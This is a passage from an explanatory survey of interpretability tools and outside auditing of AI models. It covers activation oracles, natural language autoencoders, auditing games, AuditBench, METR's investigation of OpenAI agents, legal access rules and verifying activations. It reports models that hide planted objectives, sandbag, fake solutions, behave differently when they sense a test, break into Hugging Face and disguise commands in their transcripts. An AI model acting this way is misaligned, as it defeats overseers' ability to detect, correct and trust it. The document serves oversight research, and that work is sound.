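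The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Most of the model's features lie outside the space the lens reads. When that space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. A harmful behavior that the model produces as automatically as grammar might therefore never appear in the lens's output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens finds variables but not the algorithm that computes them.

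Anthropic described a revision, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Some positions in a text give very noisy gradients, which spoil a plain average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns how much weight to give each Jacobian, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also takes its method of calculating gradients from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

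Outside attempts to reproduce the J-lens have had mixed results. A set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer, and its rank reached single digits only at the last. That lens was fitted on at most 150 sequences and the model is small and old, so the result is weak evidence about Claude, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the method works on every model.

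### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The prompt to the oracle contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder token for each activation. After an early layer, the researchers add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

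$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ and discards its length, so the oracle cannot distinguish a strong activation from a weak one with the same direction.

The researchers fine-tuned each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The correct answers all came from the text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one GPU.

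An oracle can do well without learning what the target model has worked out, because the answers come from the text. Suppose a user mentions "my patients" and an auditor asks the oracle for the user's occupation. The oracle might reconstruct the phrase from the activation and infer that the user is a doctor. It would be right, even though the target model may never have made that inference. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives it as one reason why oracles are hard to evaluate.

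The best test uses information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle had been trained on the original model and had never encountered these people, so any success above guessing had to come from the activations. They also used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets.

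| What the oracle had to find | Where the information was | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word the model hints at but never writes | The model's weights | 21% | 4% for the best earlier white-box method |
| An instruction the model follows but never reveals | The prompt, in encoded form | 59% | 52% for the best earlier white-box method |
| Facts about an invented person (open models) | The model's weights | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained oracle |

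The secret words and the biographies are cleaner evidence than the encoded instruction, which an oracle might have been able to decode for itself. They show that oracles can read information that exists only in the activations but usually fail to. The low score for biographies may be partly due to the fine-tuned models. These models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on rephrased yes-or-no questions, so they may not have firmly represented the facts.

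Oracles also answer when they have no evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. They can guess from the question alone. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains. An Anthropic team that built its own oracles found that simple rewordings of a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

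### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

The same Anthropic team developed a method that needs no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. The verbaliser takes one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to reproduce $h$ from $z$ alone. Both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

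Training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each, and the two models learn to translate between these summaries and the real activations. After that, nobody supplies any descriptions. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to $h$, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

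$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start gives about 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6–0.8.

The method helped explain a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, and in the Russian case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is unusually good evidence,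 because the search could have shown the guess to be wrong.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

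Their largest study measured evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents its situation as a test. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the description of any sampled token's activation mentioned being tested. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

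A response counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes false alarms more likely. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 4.9% of responses would count as aware. The researchers' check on ordinary coding sessions flagged 2 of 50, a similar rate, though both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. Scores just above 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness.

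Changes in the score are more convincing than its absolute level. The score rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the score fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within the noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

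### Fluent descriptions with false details

The descriptions contain many false claims about the model's input text, and claims about the input are the only ones anyone can easily check. When the input was a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

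Claims about the model's internal state are harder to judge. If a description says the model suspects a test, readers can't use the transcript to refute it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* applies this reasoning even to implausible descriptions and declines to call them false. If the verbaliser writes about dogs when the text is a baking recipe, the description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

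The verbaliser's own knowledge can also get into a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had given a hidden aim. Those researchers had trained it on fabricated documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model exploited many of these biases and concealed that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could discover this aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

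But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained what that model had learned from the fabricated documents. An activation that held only "this recipe has chocolate for a suspicious reason" might have been enough for it to fill in the rest from its weights. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, since the knowledge was in the model either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe. The oracle's test on invented people is stricter in this respect, because the oracle had no prior knowledge of them.

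### What good reconstruction proves

If the reconstructor gets close to the original activation, the description must contain information about it, but that information could simply be a copy of the text that produced the activation. Because an activation is a fixed function of that text, and the reconstructor starts with the layers that computed it, a verbatim copy could score nearly perfectly without interpreting anything. The limit of about 500 tokens prevents complete copying of longer texts, but the descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences.

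The two models could also develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the score rose. To check for subtler codes in the finished system, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

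Even an honest description with a high score can omit what an auditor needs. Suppose an activation contains two independent features in perpendicular directions. The topic contributes +1 or −1, and whether the situation is a test contributes +0.2 or −0.2, with each value equally likely. The total variance is $1 + 0.04 = 1.04$. A description that gives only the topic leaves an error of 0.04, so

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.04}{1.04} \approx 0.96$$

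If the verbaliser also adds a random guess about the test, the reconstructor can learn to ignore it, and the score stays at 0.96. Training on reconstruction therefore does little to remove either the omission or the guess. The real autoencoders score 0.6–0.8, so they leave far more unexplained than this example does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to detect false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single texts were too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, because even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates roughly where the activation lies.

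Changing a description and observing the model is a better test. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the descriptions to a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. Replacing the original activation with the reconstructed one had no effect.

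In a second experiment, the edit didn't mention the desired output. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random vector. The words "odd" and "even" hadn't changed, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

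Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, changed the output to example texts that should strongly activate a given direction. Anyone with white-box access can check these texts by running the target model on them and measuring the match. On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the examples activated 89% of sparse autoencoder features held out of training, and they matched new activations better than a natural language autoencoder did. The check catches invented examples, but the auditor still has to work out what the examples have in common, as when labelling a sparse autoencoder feature.

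### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Imperfect text can still help with a practical task, and two of the leading interpretability teams now judge their work more by such tasks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders earlier that year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well. They want researchers to choose problems that suit their skills and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems whose results anyone can check.

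Nanda had also lost confidence in the larger goal. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda began with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had influenced him. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but when researchers steered it away from representing them as tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The researchers learned something important about the model without tracing a circuit.

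Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

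Lindsey's reasons have more to do with recent models than with the failure of any one method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, someone has to look inside the network to follow it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. An investigator can check a lead from an activation verbaliser against other evidence, as with the Russian answers, but a monitor that has to decide immediately whether to stop a model often can't, which is a good reason for the team's caution.

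Compute also limits how much natural language autoencoders can monitor. They write about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Monitoring with linear probes takes far less compute.

### The case for taking networks apart

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its consequences before they had their theories, let alone by what it would achieve within ten years. This is a fair objection to judging all research by near-term tasks, but it would support almost any basic research, so it doesn't show that reverse-engineering networks is a good bet.

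*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability research by whether it beats simple black-box methods on a task, because this favours methods that win on the task whether or not they explain anything. The essay argues that natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and as monitoring tools, because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor. This undersells them as a source of leads, but the essay is right that a better score wouldn't solve either problem.

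New evidence also supports the argument in Cammarata's essay on neurons that the parts of a network are readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to examine what neurons write to the residual stream. In a sample of cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in two unrelated senses, as part of the name of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and as the name of the Gospel writer, though an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

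Verbalisers may also miss information that mechanistic methods can detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. In their audit of the altered Haiku model, they used earlier mechanistic work to choose where to train the autoencoder. They trained it just before the middle of the network because researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them.

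## What outside auditors can establish with access to internals

When an auditor reports that a model has no hidden aim, there is usually no way to check the claim. Researchers therefore test auditing methods in games where one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and another tries to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that the usual way to measure a tool in such a game is to compare how often an auditor succeeds with and without it.

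### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They used an altered Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploited biases in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested their natural language autoencoder on the same model.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the model's hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an API and did not find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this auditing game as one of several studies that treat detecting deception as a question of access.

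The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the model's biases, and searches of the training data. The game shows that this combined access helped, but not how much the activations contributed. The training data included documents that described the biases in plain English, so a team with a good lead could look up the answer. Giving a team the weights without the data would have been a better test of interpretability, but no team had that access.

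*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately do badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team examined ten models, and black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The game also can't provide a detection rate, because it had a single team that could play only once.

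### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AI agents can play the same auditing game thousands of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, the stronger of which also penalised confessions.

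The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

The best tools changed the format of the conversation:

- In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- In user sampling, a method from the game with four teams, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it in the user's role.
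- In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the target's answer.

Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote varied prompts and the tool returned all the results together.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
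| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing. On these models, five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall.

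An outside auditor would often need the developer's permission to use the best black-box tools, because most chat products don't let customers remove the chat format or write in the assistant's role. Text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents, because it prompts the model to produce similar documents. It revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

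Some white-box tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model trained to hard-code the answers to programming tests, for example, a sparse autoencoder feature for the format of competitive programming problems was active, but the agent asked generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models falsely reported faults and the agent followed up these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

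In other cases, the agent did better with white-box tools than with chat alone. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it also found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

*AuditBench* scores generously, because it allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones as long as one is right. It also doesn't test whether an auditor can clear models that have no hidden behaviour, which a real auditor must do. The hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces in a small part of a model's representations. These traces may make the behaviours easier to find than an aim that develops over a whole training run.

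Black-box auditing probably also depends on how much a model reveals in its written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined this in clinical models with planted biases. For each model, the researchers measured how often its reasoning explicitly used the bias when it chose the biased answer. This rate had a 0.79 correlation with the success of black-box audits. If newer models do more of their reasoning internally, black-box audits may lose some of their advantage.

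### Trading access for data and compute

An auditor who can't get more access might be able to get more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested whether access, queries and computing power can substitute for one another. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the target each probe could read, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had.

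| Audit task | Targets | Queries or transcripts | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect a swapped response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to internals |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

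The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for a person $x$ and $A$ is the group that person belongs to, the fairness gap is

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\big|$$

A model that approves loans with an average probability of 0.62 in one group and 0.50 in the other has a gap of 0.12. Reading the classifier's internals reduced the average error in estimates of such gaps by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap depends only on the outputs. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Using more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes.

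In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. For example, if an auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject, the developer might return the model's approval of a similar application. Goyal and colleagues made the swaps hard to notice by choosing the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

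A probe given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. These classifiers narrow from 32 neurons to 16, then 8, then one output, so the earliest layer probably keeps details of the input that later layers discard. About 100 queries per model were enough for most of the benefit.

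The third task used transcripts in which a system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the average AUC, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. Extra data did not fully make up for missing access. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers had an AUC of 0.90, while probes given only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer had an AUC of 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the AUC was 0.98.

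Part of that gain may come from how little the previous level of access included. Goyal and colleagues summarised each reply's log probabilities in eight numbers. A full set of output scores is almost as informative as the final activation, so an auditor with all the scores might gain less from the hidden layer. The gain from full access was also larger on Mistral (0.21) than on Gemma (0.08), whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

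The advantage of access was much less reliable on unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. On the hazardous multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers may reflect refusal instead of lying, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Probes given only the text and log probabilities did slightly better on those questions than probes also given hidden layers. More training data also usually made transfer slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

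These results support asking what an audit is for before deciding how much access it needs. They can't be used to estimate how much a given level of access would improve an audit of a frontier model, because the classifiers take only five numbers as input and the language models were tested with only one kind of audit. A better method might get more from the same access, so the curves are lower bounds on what auditors can achieve. However, Goyal and colleagues plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which somewhat inflates the scores in those plots.

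### Internal evidence in a written report

An auditor also has to turn evidence into a report that others can check. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how adding information about a model's internals affects a report written by another language model.

The test used 60 passages from laws and other policy documents. For each passage, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote ten reports on matters such as who had to do what, using a different package of evidence for each report. Some packages highlighted relevant parts of the passage. Others described how Gemma 2 2B had processed the passage, using sparse autoencoder labels, the logit lens, steering results and written descriptions derived from the sparse autoencoder. As a control, one package described how Gemma had processed a different passage, and Qwen wasn't told this.

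Human reviewers scored the reports for four of the packages on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding is how well a report ties its claims to the passage. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which covers reading too much into internal evidence or citing irrelevant evidence.

| Evidence besides the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
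| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the report writer had internal evidence instead of highlights, it cited far more items, but its claims were less well grounded. Giving it both restored the grounding and made the reports slightly more useful, though the writer then had about 23 items to work from instead of 3.

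The most worrying result came from the control, in which the writer received sparse autoencoder entries from the wrong passage. All 60 reports received the worst score for misuse, yet 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness, because the writer could still read the passage itself. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The writer cited about 96% of the available entries, compared with 93% when they came from the right passage. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would probably not notice the misuse.

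Yoo also used patching to find where Gemma's activations affected its answers to simple questions about obligations. Only activations in a few layers at the last token had an effect, and it disappeared when the prompt was reworded. The reports, meanwhile, freely used broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability".

Both models are small by current standards. The task also gives internal evidence little chance to help, because the passage determines what a law requires regardless of Gemma's activations. In an audit for hidden aims, the activations might be the main evidence. The misuse scores also exaggerate the contrast, because a report without internal evidence has none to misuse. The experiment still gives a reason to include deliberately mismatched evidence when testing automated auditors, which would be easy to do.

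### What auditors received in 2026

Outside evaluators of closed models get what the developer agrees to provide, which in 2026 was mostly text.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a version without some of its safety restrictions. It also provided answers to a questionnaire and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post.

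A more serious investigation followed in July, after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

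The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's proposed remedies would work. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the researchers couldn't query it. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, although they could ask for more data.

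METR could therefore reconstruct in detail what the agents did, but its account of their motives relies on what they wrote. Nobody on the team could patch the main model to test whether a stated reason had driven its actions. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Some of the attacking agents had run on that model, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading analysis.

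OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that some drafting decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

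METR first worked mainly from documents at Anthropic. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Six METR staff now have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October. Under that arrangement, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

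OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details of most of the assignments, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
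| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | The tests themselves, over six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The model's internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

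Of these four assignments, only Goodfire's is explicitly an analysis of internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, can still be very useful to the other assessors, who could use them to find out when a behaviour first appeared without reading any activations.

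Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers may not see all the evidence, but these terms should help them tell when some is missing.

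OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

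### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 gives independent auditors a general right to examine a model's internals. The AI Act comes closer, because Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. That wording could cover activations, although the article doesn't mention them. An organisation such as METR can't use this power on its own. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, so it doesn't give auditors a general right of access either.

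SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". As Goyal and colleagues explain, the definition covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, includes audit requirements for frontier developers.

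The embedded assessments therefore depend mostly on contracts. A developer that dislikes the terms can negotiate different ones next time or choose another assessor.

### Whether the activations are genuine

An auditor who receives a file of activations needs to know that they came from the model the public uses. The developer could send data from an older version by mistake, or deliberately send data from a better-behaved one.

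If the auditor can run the supplied weights, checking the activations is straightforward. The auditor chooses some of the prompts, computes the activations again and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Suppose the developer has altered a fraction $f$ of the records. The chance that $n$ random checks find at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, but they will almost certainly find none if only one record in a million is false.

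Confirming that the deployed model uses these weights is harder. The auditor can send the same prompts to the supplied model and the public product, then compare the answers, or the log probabilities if the product provides them. A large difference would suggest a different model, although a safety filter or hidden instructions could also cause one. A match is weaker evidence, because a developer could supply a model that behaves like the real one on ordinary prompts but differs on rare ones. Even a match on every possible prompt would not prove that the internals are the same, as networks A and B show.

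Before the audit, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. The auditor can then confirm that the supplied weights match the fingerprint, so the developer can't switch models partway through. But the fingerprint doesn't show which weights the public servers use. Verifying that would require either hardware that reports what it has loaded in a way the developer can't fake, or a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from the weights with that fingerprint. In 2024, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an auditing system around such proofs, which can keep the weights secret. However, the proofs take a lot of computation, and the demonstrations used models far smaller than a frontier language model.

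The task with swapped responses suggests a partial check for an auditor who has activations but no weights. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer, because the layers have to be consistent with one another and with the query. Their experiment used real activations from another input as the fakes. It didn't test activations that a developer who knew about the probe could design to fool it.

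For now, auditors mostly have to trust the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible today and place the best current practice at the lowest.

In the meantime, an auditor can test whether the transcripts it receives are complete, as METR did in its investigation. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR didn't notice any signs of redaction. To check for missing transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This works because the messages and the transcripts record the same events separately, so a missing transcript leaves messages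 that match no action in the collection.

The model, as well as the developer, could falsify records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised the command it ran as a different one. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a more capable model might hide them better. An auditor may therefore need to protect the record from both the model and the developer.

### Secrecy and the case for access

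Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues cite the need to protect trade secrets and private or sensitive information. They also note that people have used even ordinary API access to copy models' abilities, extract training data and bypass safeguards. Access to activations would reveal more, and leaked weights would let anyone run the model without restrictions.

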